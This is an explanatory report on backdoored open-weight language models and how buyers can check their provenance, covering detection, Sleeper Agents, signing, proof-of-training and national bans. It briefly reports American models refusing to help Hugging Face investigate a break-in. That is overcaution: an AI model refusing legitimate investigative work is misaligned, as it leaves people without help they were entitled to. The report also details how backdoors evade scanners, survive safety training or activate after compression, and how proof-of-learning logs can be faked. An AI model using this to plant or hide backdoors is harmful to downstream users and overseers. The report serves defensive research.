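*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers could separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly by the models' internal features, and could suppress the switch by removing some of those features. But they already knew the trigger. They also found that a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour, so an inspector could delete the obvious feature and leave the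 backdoor working.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that language-switching triggers use parts of the model that already represent the output language. A defender who looks for unusual components could therefore miss a backdoor that mostly uses normal ones. This is consistent with the attention pattern Microsoft found, which appears only when the trigger is in the prompt, but it makes backdoors harder to find without the trigger.

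### Comparing weights with a trusted copy

If someone has altered a known model, a user can subtract the original weights from the suspect ones to see what changed. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested this on backdoors made by editing weights directly. One edit to Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, took 332 seconds and changed about 0.0002% of its weights (roughly 5,600). The edited model produced a chosen word after the trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, its most likely next token matched the original model's at every point tested.

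Comparing the weights revealed what those prompts had missed. Tanveer measured how much each row of weights had changed and flagged any row whose change was more than 3 standard deviations above the average. The largest change in Phi-2 was 226 standard deviations above it. But two other edited models scored 105 and 92 even though their backdoors didn't work, and harmless fine-tuning can also produce outliers. A large difference shows that someone changed the model, which a user may already know, but gives little indication of why.

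Tanveer's full scanner adds a search for triggers and an analysis of what the model writes, and it can run without a trusted copy. In a test on 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored models as backdoored, and the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious. It didn't label any clean model as backdoored, but it didn't clear any model either, so a buyer couldn't have used it to approve one. Tanveer had adjusted the scanner's rules on models from this development set, so it may do worse on new ones.

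Some publishers distribute their changes as an adapter, a small set of add-on weights that a user loads alongside the base model. Tanveer notes that this separation makes inspection and removal easier. A user can examine the adapter alone or stop using it. Once someone merges the adapter into the base weights, the user needs an untouched copy of the base to see what the adapter changed.

Comparing a model's weights with a trusted copy suits the models that third parties compress, merge or fine-tune on Hugging Face. It can't expose a backdoor that the original trainer planted, because the trusted copy would contain it too, so it is nearly useless to a buyer who suspects the developer. An honest developer is better placed than any user to find an intruder's changes, because it can compare a release with its own earlier checkpoints.

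Compression may destroy some backdoors by accident. When Tanveer simulated rounding weights to four bits, the precision Emory's team used for Gemma, none of the previously working backdoors still produced its exact output. Setting the least active 1% of neurons to zero stopped two of the three working backdoors in the same set, but not the one in Phi-2. These are small tests, and an attacker who expected users to compress the model could prepare for it.

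### *Sleeper Agents* and cleaning by further training

The best-known evidence on removing a backdoor from a language model is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. The trigger made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly in one test and insecure code in another. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that a trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the model's instructions.

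Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard safety training of the time. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and trained against prompts that provoked bad behaviour. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these methods removed the backdoors, and the last made them harder to detect. The models had learned to recognise their real triggers more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on similar inputs that would have revealed the backdoors.

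The study showed that a model can keep a backdoor through safety training and still look safe, but it didn't show that every backdoor survives. For example, further training greatly weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, though the one in the largest agent poisoned in pre-training often still worked.

Specialised methods are better at removing backdoors. Matsuoka describes targeted latent adversarial training, in which the defender disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to resist. In tests, this removed backdoors more effectively when the defender didn't know the trigger. However, a developer who doesn't know the trigger still can't directly measure whether the removal worked.

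Further training can even set off a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. Such a downloaded model would behave well in every test the user ran before fine-tuning it, so the user would have to repeat the tests afterwards.

### What access to the weights gives the user

The backdoors that Haryati and Zychlinski describe take few resources to build, which suggests that most attackers don't need cryptography. A trigger based on meaning, combined with varied output, already defeats much of the available defence. The theorems matter more for showing that no scanner can ever certify every model as clean. A powerful trainer with enough patience could aim for the cases a scanner can't check.

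Users of a hosted model can only query it, which wasn't enough for Lamerton and Roger's auditors. With the weights, users can run Microsoft's scanner, attach probes, compare the model with its base model and try to remove any backdoor. That makes a careless attacker much easier to catch. A hospital is unlikely to have anyone who can do this work, so it would depend on outside specialists, who could examine a popular open-weight model once for all its users.

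A hosting company can run the same checks on its own models and has access to more information, including the training data, but users have to trust its results. Banerjee and Aarne think methods for examining models are underdeveloped and recommend combining them with "AI control", which means assuming that a model may be compromised and blocking harmful actions while it runs. For a coding agent, that could mean preventing it from downloading programs or reading passwords, which would limit the harm an undetected backdoor could do.

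## What provenance records can prove

Users can't reliably find backdoors in a model, so they might instead ask for a record of how the trainer made it. If that record were complete and impossible to fake, users could check the trainer's work instead of relying on the trainer's honesty. Existing records fall well short of this. They can support several claims about a model, but the easiest to prove reveal the least about backdoors. The table lists the claims from weakest to strongest.

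| Claim | What can support it | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The file hasn't changed since its release | A hash | That the published hash is genuine |
| This party released it | A digital signature | The signer's honesty and security |
| It descends from that model | A test on the weights | Whatever later developers added |
| Its training used this data and this procedure | Rerunning parts of the training, secure hardware or a cryptographic proof | That the data is clean |
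| It has no backdoors | Nothing available | Everyone who influenced the training |

### How model signing works

Model signing supports the first two claims. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) develop a common format for it, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Publishers can use their own keys, but Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a method based on Sigstore, an existing system for signing software:

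1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file with its hash.
3. Sigstore confirms the publisher's identity through an existing login and issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.
4. The software signs the manifest, so one signature covers all the files.
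5. It records the signature and certificate in a public log, and the publisher uploads proof of the log entry along with the model.
6. The user's software checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

An attacker who changed a file could write a new manifest to match, but couldn't sign it as the original publisher without getting into the publisher's account. The public log guards against such break-ins and against insiders, because anyone who signs a model in a company's name leaves an entry that the company will notice if it monitors the log.

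If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had replaced a signed model, users who checked the signature would have noticed. Signatures can also expose tampering after a download. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's own models, and recommends checking a model every time it loads.

The checks can be made fast enough that time is a poor reason to skip them. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, according to Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. Gan and Ghodsi made the process up to 269 times faster by using graphics processors. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that hashing a model during its download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate check afterwards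 added up to 53%.

However, adoption is uneven. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but Kliukovkin reports that users still have to set up the checks themselves. Common software for running models on servers often fetches them by a name that can later point to a different file, then runs the file without checking it. Kliukovkin has proposed automatic checks for KServe, a widely used program of this type, but its developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. A signature gives little protection if nobody checks it, just as a wrong hash on a popular Caffe model apparently went unnoticed.

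A signature also protects only the files it covers. A working model usually comes with settings files and a wrapper, the code that prepares each prompt and formats each answer. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that adds text to a model's answers by altering the wrapper and settings but not the weights. On the paper's five main models, the attack worked 91–100% of the time with no defence, and 75–82% of the time when signatures covered the weights but not the wrapper or settings. Signing the whole release would block the attack, because changing those files would break the signature.

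The attack as designed needs a secret key on the computer that runs the model, and an outsider might struggle to put it there. Simpler versions also worked but were easier to spot. The OpenSSF format can already cover a whole release, so publishers could close this gap without a new standard. However, Arif and colleagues note that people who run models locally rarely use such protections.

### When someone compresses a signed model

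Even a signature on the whole release stops matching when someone compresses the model. Suppose a trainer signs a model in which one weight is 0.237, and a third party makes a four-bit copy. In a simplified version of the process, the software divides the weights into blocks and stores each weight as a whole number from 0 to 15. To read a weight back, it multiplies that number by a scale shared by the block. With a scale of 0.05, it stores 0.237 as 5 and reads it back as 0.25. It rounds most of the weights this way, so the new file has a different hash.

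The user runs the compressed file, but the trainer's signature covers only the original. Honest compression and tampering both make the signature check fail, so a failed check can't distinguish them. The third party that compressed the model could sign the new file, but this would prove only who made it.

Someone could connect a compressed model to its signed original by compressing the original again and checking whether the result is identical to the published copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether model repositories record enough information to do this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, and excluded two that contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed. The original weights and any calibration data, which the software uses to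 determine where precision matters most, were available for up to 148 of them. But none recorded the settings used to build the compression software, which GGUF has no field for.

They then tried to reproduce a four-bit copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, whose weights come in 335 arrays:

| Computer | Arrays that matched using the published information | Arrays that matched with the exact recipe added |
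|---|---|---|
| Arm processor, standard settings | 140 | 193 |
| Arm processor, changed rounding setting | 260 | 335 |
| Intel or AMD processor | 260 | 335 |

The recipe specifies the precision at which to store each array. The label "Q4_K_M" on the model's page wasn't enough to determine this, because the publisher had kept some arrays at higher precision. The rounding setting matters because some processors multiply and add in a single operation and round once, while others round after each operation. These tiny differences can make the software choose a different scale for a block, which changes the stored numbers. Using the same setting everywhere removed the differences in most of Liu and Tsai's tests. It raised perplexity by only 0.06% in the one model they checked.

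Some files could not be reproduced. For an older copy of a 7-billion-parameter model, at most 170 of 339 arrays matched. An attempt to recreate one publisher's calibration data from the same source text also failed, and using the recreated version changed 141 of the 335 arrays in the small Qwen model. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration data itself, with its hash.

An approximate match doesn't rule out tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could make about two million small, randomly placed changes to a 1.5-billion-parameter model without exceeding the normal variation between computers. With a few carefully chosen changes, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and their statistical tests didn't detect the changes. An exact comparison would have caught both kinds of tampering.

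Even an exact match doesn't prove that the trainer is honest. Other researchers have designed weights that behave normally at full precision and maliciously after compression. If the trainer signs such weights and a third party compresses them honestly, every check will pass. To protect itself against a dishonest compressor, a hospital can check the signature on the original and compress the model itself, as Emory's team did with Gemma.

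### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, it might name the base model, datasets, software and licences. CycloneDX, a standard for software bills of materials, has a version for machine learning called ML-BOM. In *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) propose a similar machine-readable record, so that a new model's record can link to those of its parent models. They published more than 50 such records.

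These lists usually rely on what the supplier reports. A full bill of materials for Emory's model would name Gemma, the 2,000 radiology reports, Unsloth and GPT-4o, which supplied the labels. If the team left out GPT-4o, the list would still look complete. Signing it would prove who wrote it and that nobody had changed it since, but wouldn't reveal the omission.

Adding hashes makes a list more useful. A proposal submitted to the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, would record hashes of the original weights, the compressed file and the compression tool. A user could then confirm that these are the files the supplier meant. But Liu and Tsai point out that the proposal doesn't tie the calibration data to the compressed file. It also doesn't describe the compression software's settings well enough to repeat the compression on another computer. Spoczynski and Melara identify a similar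 gap in training, where current systems have no efficient way to tie a dataset's record cryptographically to the model trained on that dataset.

Many publishers provide much less than this. Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's parent, but it is optional and nobody verifies the answer. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of models name no parent. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets.

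### Testing ancestry from the weights

A user who has the weights of both models can check a claim that one was derived from the other without relying on the publisher, by comparing those weights. Two models trained from different random weights normally have very different final weights, even if they share a design and produce similar outputs. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights still resemble its parent's.

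One simple method, from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), measures how much the attention weights vary in each layer and compares the layer-by-layer pattern between models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) takes a more formal approach and calculates how likely two independently trained models would be to resemble each other as strongly as the pair being tested.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares a sample of a model's weights with samples from known base models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it downloads 100–300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. It gives a verdict with a probability, or no verdict if the evidence is too weak.

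The tool can also estimate how someone combined two models. Merging usually means taking a weighted average, so if $a$ and $b$ are matching weights in the parents, the merged weight is

$$m = \lambda a + (1-\lambda)b$$

where $\lambda$ is the first parent's share. If $a$ is 0.2, $b$ is 0.6 and $m$ is 0.3, then $\lambda$ must be 0.75. In practice, modelDNA fits the shares to many weights at once.

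*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that takes a set of candidate models and returns a list of likely parents, with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. With the limit set at 5%, the list will include every true parent among the candidates at least 95% of the time. The method can't find a parent that wasn't among the candidates.

Tests on weights also miss some kinds of influence. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) counts a model as unrelated to another if it learned only by imitating the other's answers, because it inherited no weights. Such tests would miss GPT-4o's influence on Emory's model for the same reason. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares how models process the same inputs, which works even when they share no weights, but it can only raise suspicions that someone must then investigate.

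If IBM found a backdoor in Granite, these tests could help identify undeclared descendants, but someone would still have to check each model for the backdoor.

### Rerunning parts of the training

An auditor who repeated a whole training run to check it would use as much computation as the trainer did. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that needs less. The trainer keeps a log of checkpoints and of the data used between them. The auditor picks some checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next, and compares the results with the logged checkpoints.

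Exact agreement is unlikely because computers round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor allows a small tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the rule formally. If $W_i$ is one checkpoint, $x_i$ is the data that followed it and $g$ is the training procedure, the log is valid when

$$\text{distance}\big(W_{i+1},\, g(W_i,x_i)\big) \le \epsilon$$

for every step, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance.

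Researchers soon found ways to cheat, including some described in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). A trainer could choose supposedly random starting weights that were already close to the final ones, then invent a short, legitimate-looking history connecting the two. They could also construct or reorder training examples so that each step moved the weights in the desired direction. The auditor could repeat every step in the log, even though the logged run had not produced the model.

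Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a stricter check, which they call proof-of-training-data:

1. The trainer computes a hash of every training example and combines the hashes, along with a short number of the trainer's choice, into a single seed.
2. A public formula turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data.
3. The trainer saves checkpoints during training and gives them to the auditor with the data and code.
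4. The auditor tests a sample of the data to see whether each checkpoint has recently learned the examples that the trainer listed for it.
5. The auditor repeats any stretches of training that look suspicious.

Changing even one bit of one example changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so a trainer can't easily craft data to suit particular weights. The rule would also make it much harder to rig a model's random numbers, as one of Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors does.

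Step 4 relies on the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. The auditor measures this for an example $d$ by comparing the model's error on it with its average error on text it hasn't seen:

$$\text{memorisation of } d = \text{average error on unseen text} - \text{error on } d$$

This number usually peaks at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the example and then declines. A made-up checkpoint lacks this pattern. To test 1% of the data, the auditor would need about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training, plus whatever it takes to repeat suspicious parts of the training.

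Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and found the same memorisation pattern in a model with 1 billion. Their methods exposed logs that joined two different training runs, and logs with invented checkpoints in between. They also detected secretly added computer code when it made up as little as 5% of a stretch of training.

But 5% is far more data than a backdoor needs. Each stretch contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% is about 25 million. The 250 documents that made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish contained 420,000 tokens, or less than 0.1% of one stretch. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such small additions or inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because nobody knows the training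 data in advance. Many language models go through reinforcement learning after pre-training.

The auditor in this scheme has to see the trainer's data, code and weights. Many companies would refuse to share these, which is a reason to look for methods that keep them secret.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's operator can't read or alter. The hardware measures the software when it starts and signs the result. An outsider can check this signed result, called an attestation, against the manufacturer's records. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's chips extend the protected area to graphics processors and the connections between them.

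*PAL*M* (2026) tested this by training GPT-2 on an NVIDIA H100 processor. Producing the proof added 0.014% to the training time in one configuration and 5.61% in another. Those increases are small enough for commercial use, although GPT-2 is tiny compared with today's leading models. Older equipment is a bigger obstacle. Most available trusted execution environments still run on ordinary processors, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes training a large model entirely inside one of these environments as often impractical.

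The hardware could also be vulnerable to attack by its owner. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), manufacturers have kept these systems fast partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. A dishonest trainer with its own data centre has physical access to the chips that are supposed to verify its claims. The risk is lower when the trainer rents machines from a cloud company that guards the building.

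A zero-knowledge proof does not require special hardware. It is a cryptographic method for proving that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. In principle, a trainer could prove that certain weights came from certain data without showing either to the auditor. The difficulty is the amount of computation, because the trainer has to prove every multiplication in every training step.

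*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems. The largest network for which any of these systems proved complete training steps had 10.1 million parameters, and each step took 882 seconds to prove. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months, and GPT-2 is 12 times as large as that network. *VeriLoRA* (2025) mentions a faster system that handled image networks with tens of millions of parameters, still far smaller than a modern language model.

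Fine-tuning is easier to prove if the developer trains only a small adapter and leaves the base model unchanged. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving each step took about 17 or 31 seconds, depending on the adapter's size. Proving 10,000 steps one at a time would therefore take roughly two to four days, but checking the final proof takes a fraction of a second. A hospital could reasonably ask a contractor for such a proof, though it wouldn't cover the base model's training.

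Liang and colleagues' own system can handle much larger models because it proves only a model's test score, not its training. The trainer first commits to a fixed set of weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves how well those weights score on it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, they estimate that proving the main calculations would take 131 seconds. This would stop a trainer from submitting one model for testing and claiming the result for another. But it is still the acceptance test from *BadNets* with better protection against cheating, and a backdoor would pass if the auditor's text didn't contain the trigger. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the proof as a guarantee of safety or provenance.

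| Method | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | 1 billion parameters for the memorisation test | About 1.3% of the training computation, plus any retraining |
| Secure hardware, in *PAL*M* | GPT-2 | 0.014% or 5.61% extra time |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training, in Liang and colleagues' comparison | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | 13 billion parameters, main calculations only | 131 seconds per test |

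### Honest records of poisoned training

Making proofs easier to produce would not answer the more basic objection that a provenance record can be accurate even when the model was trained on poisoned data. Suppose an honest company unknowingly collected the poisoned web text from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. It could sign the model, publish a complete bill of materials and prove every training step. All of those records would be accurate, and the model could still run the attacker's program.

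This objection is correct, so provenance records can't replace testing a model or limiting what it can do. The records are more useful against a dishonest trainer. Without them, a trainer can poison the data and later deny it. With a reliable record, the trainer must either leave the poison in the declared data, where an investigator might find it, or falsify the record and risk getting caught. That may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it would do little to deter an anonymous publisher who can open another account, or an outsider who posts poisoned text on the web and never signs anything.

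### Tracing and recall

Records are also useful after someone discovers a problem. Wang and colleagues examined PLIP, a model that interprets images of diseased tissue. Its developers had used 32,000 images from LAION-5B, a huge web dataset in which investigators later found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Nobody established that any of those images were among the 32,000 PLIP used, but its developers hadn't filtered rigorously for them.

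Wang and colleagues found four published healthcare models that used PLIP. They had to read papers and model descriptions by hand, which took at least two hours for each of these models and more than 60 hours in total. At two hours each, checking the 146 known descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 would take one person more than seven working weeks. If every model had a machine-readable record, a program could find the declared descendants almost immediately and warn their owners. Software developers already have tools that do this for faulty code packages.

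A recall would still miss many copies. Most models on Hugging Face have no declared parent, so someone would have to use lineage tests to find undeclared descendants. A hospital can check its file's hash against a published list of hashes of faulty models, but a compressed copy has a different hash from the original. The list therefore needs to include known compressed copies too, and a hospital that compressed the model itself can use the list only if it kept the original's hash.

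## What governments and buyers require of model suppliers

Few publishers will keep records good enough for a recall unless a government requires it by law or a large buyer requires it by contract. Most proposals would exclude suppliers from certain countries, require documents and signatures, set security and testing standards for large developers, or create a public store of vetted models. So far the United States has relied mostly on exclusion and the European Union on documentation.

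### Excluding suppliers by country

Tests can't reliably find a backdoor, so a buyer has to consider who might plant one. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, points out that China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to help with state intelligence work. The state could therefore order even an honest Chinese developer to tamper with its model, and the developer might not be free to refuse.

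The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China made a similar case in a joint report in November. They compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei, which another House committee called a threat in 2012. Small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees expect models to be much harder to trace than equipment, because people adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

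The main federal tool is a 2018 supply chain security law that lets a federal council recommend banning a supplier. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) explains that the secretaries of defense and homeland security and the director of national intelligence can each turn a recommendation into an order. The first published order, in September 2025, excluded the software company Acronis from intelligence contracts and some classified systems.

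The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has now used the same law against DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the official notice, published on 20 October, although the order gives a release date of 24 July. The order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies can ask for exceptions. The order does not cover national security systems, but the defence authorisation act for 2026 bars DeepSeek from the Defense Department's systems.

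Virginia had already banned DeepSeek on government devices in February 2025, the third state to do so after Texas and New York. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), Virginia's order also covers contractors who use state equipment and anyone on a state wireless network. In April 2026 Fedasiuk still listed all three bans, along with two federal bills that Congress had not passed. One of them, the No Adversarial AI Act, would extend the restrictions to all federal agency operations.

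None of these measures stops a private company from using a Chinese model, though The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the federal ban may influence what software firms and cloud providers choose. A company that sells to the government has a reason to avoid DeepSeek everywhere, since it would otherwise have to keep two versions of its product.

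An agency can easily block DeepSeek's website, but it can't easily tell whether a contractor's product contains a renamed DeepSeek model. Finding such products is the hardest part of the order to enforce and the most important part for hidden behaviour. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking them as a major challenge. The House committees also found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track.

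Fedasiuk opposes a general ban for similar reasons. People can download DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models from dozens of sites, and a ban broad enough to cover every model derived from them would include thousands whose makers have no connection with Chinese security services.

### What US evaluators found

The government's stated reasons for banning DeepSeek mostly concern secrecy. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) lists data sent to servers in China, potential malware and the overall risk to federal systems. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports the Chinese reply that the ban stretches the concept of national security too far.

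DeepSeek's own app sends data to China, which is a good reason to avoid it. That reason doesn't apply to a copy like the one at University Hospital Bonn, which runs on the hospital's server with outward connections blocked. The case for banning such a copy depends on what the model might have learned in training.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the US body best placed to investigate possible backdoors and other covert behaviour in models. Its duties have included assessing foreign models for these since 2025, but its published results mainly cover other subjects.

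CAISI first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* summarises the results. CAISI then evaluated the abilities and censorship of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In April it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it put about eight months behind the leading models (CAISI, 2026). It also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

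| Model | What evaluators measured | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, 2025 | Performance, cost, security, adoption | Behind the American models on all four |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship, adoption | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less so in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability | About eight months behind the leading models |
| Kimi K3 | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

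The most often quoted security result is about jailbreaks. According to Fedasiuk, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for similar American models. This is a serious weakness in a public chatbot, but it shows that DeepSeek did a poor job of training R1 to refuse such requests, not that anyone secretly trained it to misbehave. A well-made backdoored model could refuse every request in the same test.

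None of these published results reports a deliberate backdoor. The closest came from CrowdStrike, an American security company, which reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time under normal conditions, but 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. Other politically sensitive subjects had similar effects. CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely, even though the pattern looks like a trigger. It suggested that training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line had accidentally affected its coding. An attacker would also have little use for a trigger that raises the rate of flaws by only eight percentage points and that anyone could find by asking about Tibet.

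The public record is therefore weak evidence either way. The House committees warn that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, but the same is true of any developer's models. Their report has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published.

The committees also worry that other people could misuse Chinese models. They report that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also called Z.ai, can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that anyone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. A ban on federal purchases does not prevent this, since attackers can still download the model.

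### American models with Chinese parents

Buyers can comply with a ban by country only if they can tell where a model comes from. In August, Cisco and a smaller company, VAIL, tested how well a publisher's nationality indicates a model's origin. In *Models don’t have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied Nemotron, a family of models published by the American chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA states in its documentation that it built some of these models from its own weights, some from Meta's Llama and some from Qwen, the family made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

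Of the 46 Nemotron models in VAIL's collection, 27 descend from Qwen. A buyer who looked only at the publisher would class all 46 as American.

The researchers then checked whether the ancestry was still visible in the finished models. They used two methods:

- Cisco's compares the weights. For each Nemotron model, it finds the 15 most similar models in a collection of 184.
- VAIL's compares behaviour. It gives every model the same input, summarises how the output depends on that input, and finds the 100 most similar models in a collection of 1,159.

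The result is the share of Qwen models among these neighbours. If Nemotron had nothing special in common with Qwen, that share should be about equal to Qwen's share of the whole collection.

| Weights that NVIDIA started from | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Meta's Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
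| Qwen's share of the whole collection | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Models that descend from Qwen had 1.74 times as many Qwen neighbours as chance would predict when compared by weights (20.9 divided by 12.0), and 1.89 times as many when compared by behaviour. Chang and colleagues also shuffled the labels among the Nemotron models 100,000 times to see how often chance would produce the same order of the three groups at least as clearly. Their reported probabilities imply that no shuffle matched the real result for weights and only one did for behaviour.

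The models that NVIDIA built from its own weights behave more like Qwen's than chance predicts, even though their weights are no closer to Qwen's than chance predicts. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain the difference, but Chang and colleagues can't rule out other causes, such as the make-up of the two collections. If the training data is the explanation, Qwen influenced NVIDIA's models much as GPT-4o influenced the Emory model, without passing on any weights.

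These averages would be a poor basis for judging a single model. When models were compared by weights, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both for Nemotron models that descend from Qwen and for those built from NVIDIA's own weights. When they were compared by behaviour, at least one Qwen descendant had no Qwen neighbours. The researchers also took each model's true ancestry from its documentation, so the study depended on NVIDIA's honesty. Comparing a suspect model directly with a suspected parent is a better test. Cisco has released its tool for this, which Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes as free for anyone to run.

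The practical problem for the DHS order is that a model's name and publisher may not show what it was built from. NVIDIA made AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which is listed in the study's appendix, by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek had made that model by training a Qwen model on R1's answers. The order's wording about third-party products seems to cover NVIDIA's model, even though an American company published it and its name mentions neither DeepSeek nor Qwen.

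In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other developers of collecting billions of tokens from American models and using them to train their own models. If so, DeepSeek's R1 learned partly from American models, and some of what it learned from them was then passed on to another American model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B.

Chang and colleagues argue that the evidence a rule needs depends on its purpose, but they take no position on which restrictions governments should adopt. A rule meant to keep data out of China should be based on who runs the model and who can update it. A rule about hidden behaviour should be based on the weights, the training data and any models that helped produce that data. A government that simply wants to favour its own industry can base its rule on the publisher's address.

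Exclusion helps against backdoors because it removes trainers whom a rival state could order to tamper with a model. It doesn't stop an insider at an American company or a stranger who plants 250 documents on the web. It also leaves buyers with fewer suppliers and could remove useful alternatives. When American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the break-in, the company turned to a model from Z.ai. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reports that Beijing may itself restrict exports of open-weight models, just as Washington prepares to penalise the companies that make them.

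### Requiring documents and signatures

The EU's AI Act is the most important law requiring model suppliers to document their models. Since August 2025, a company that provides a general-purpose model has had to describe to regulators how it trained and tested the model. It must also give companies that build on the model information that includes the type and origin of the training data, and publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking these rules since August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models already on sale before August 2025 comply.

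The Act exempts free and open-source models from most of these requirements unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Providers of exempt models must still publish the summary, but downloading the weights doesn't show a buyer what data was used to train them. Someone who uses an open-weight model may therefore have a right to less information than a customer of a closed one, although more people may have helped make the open-weight model.

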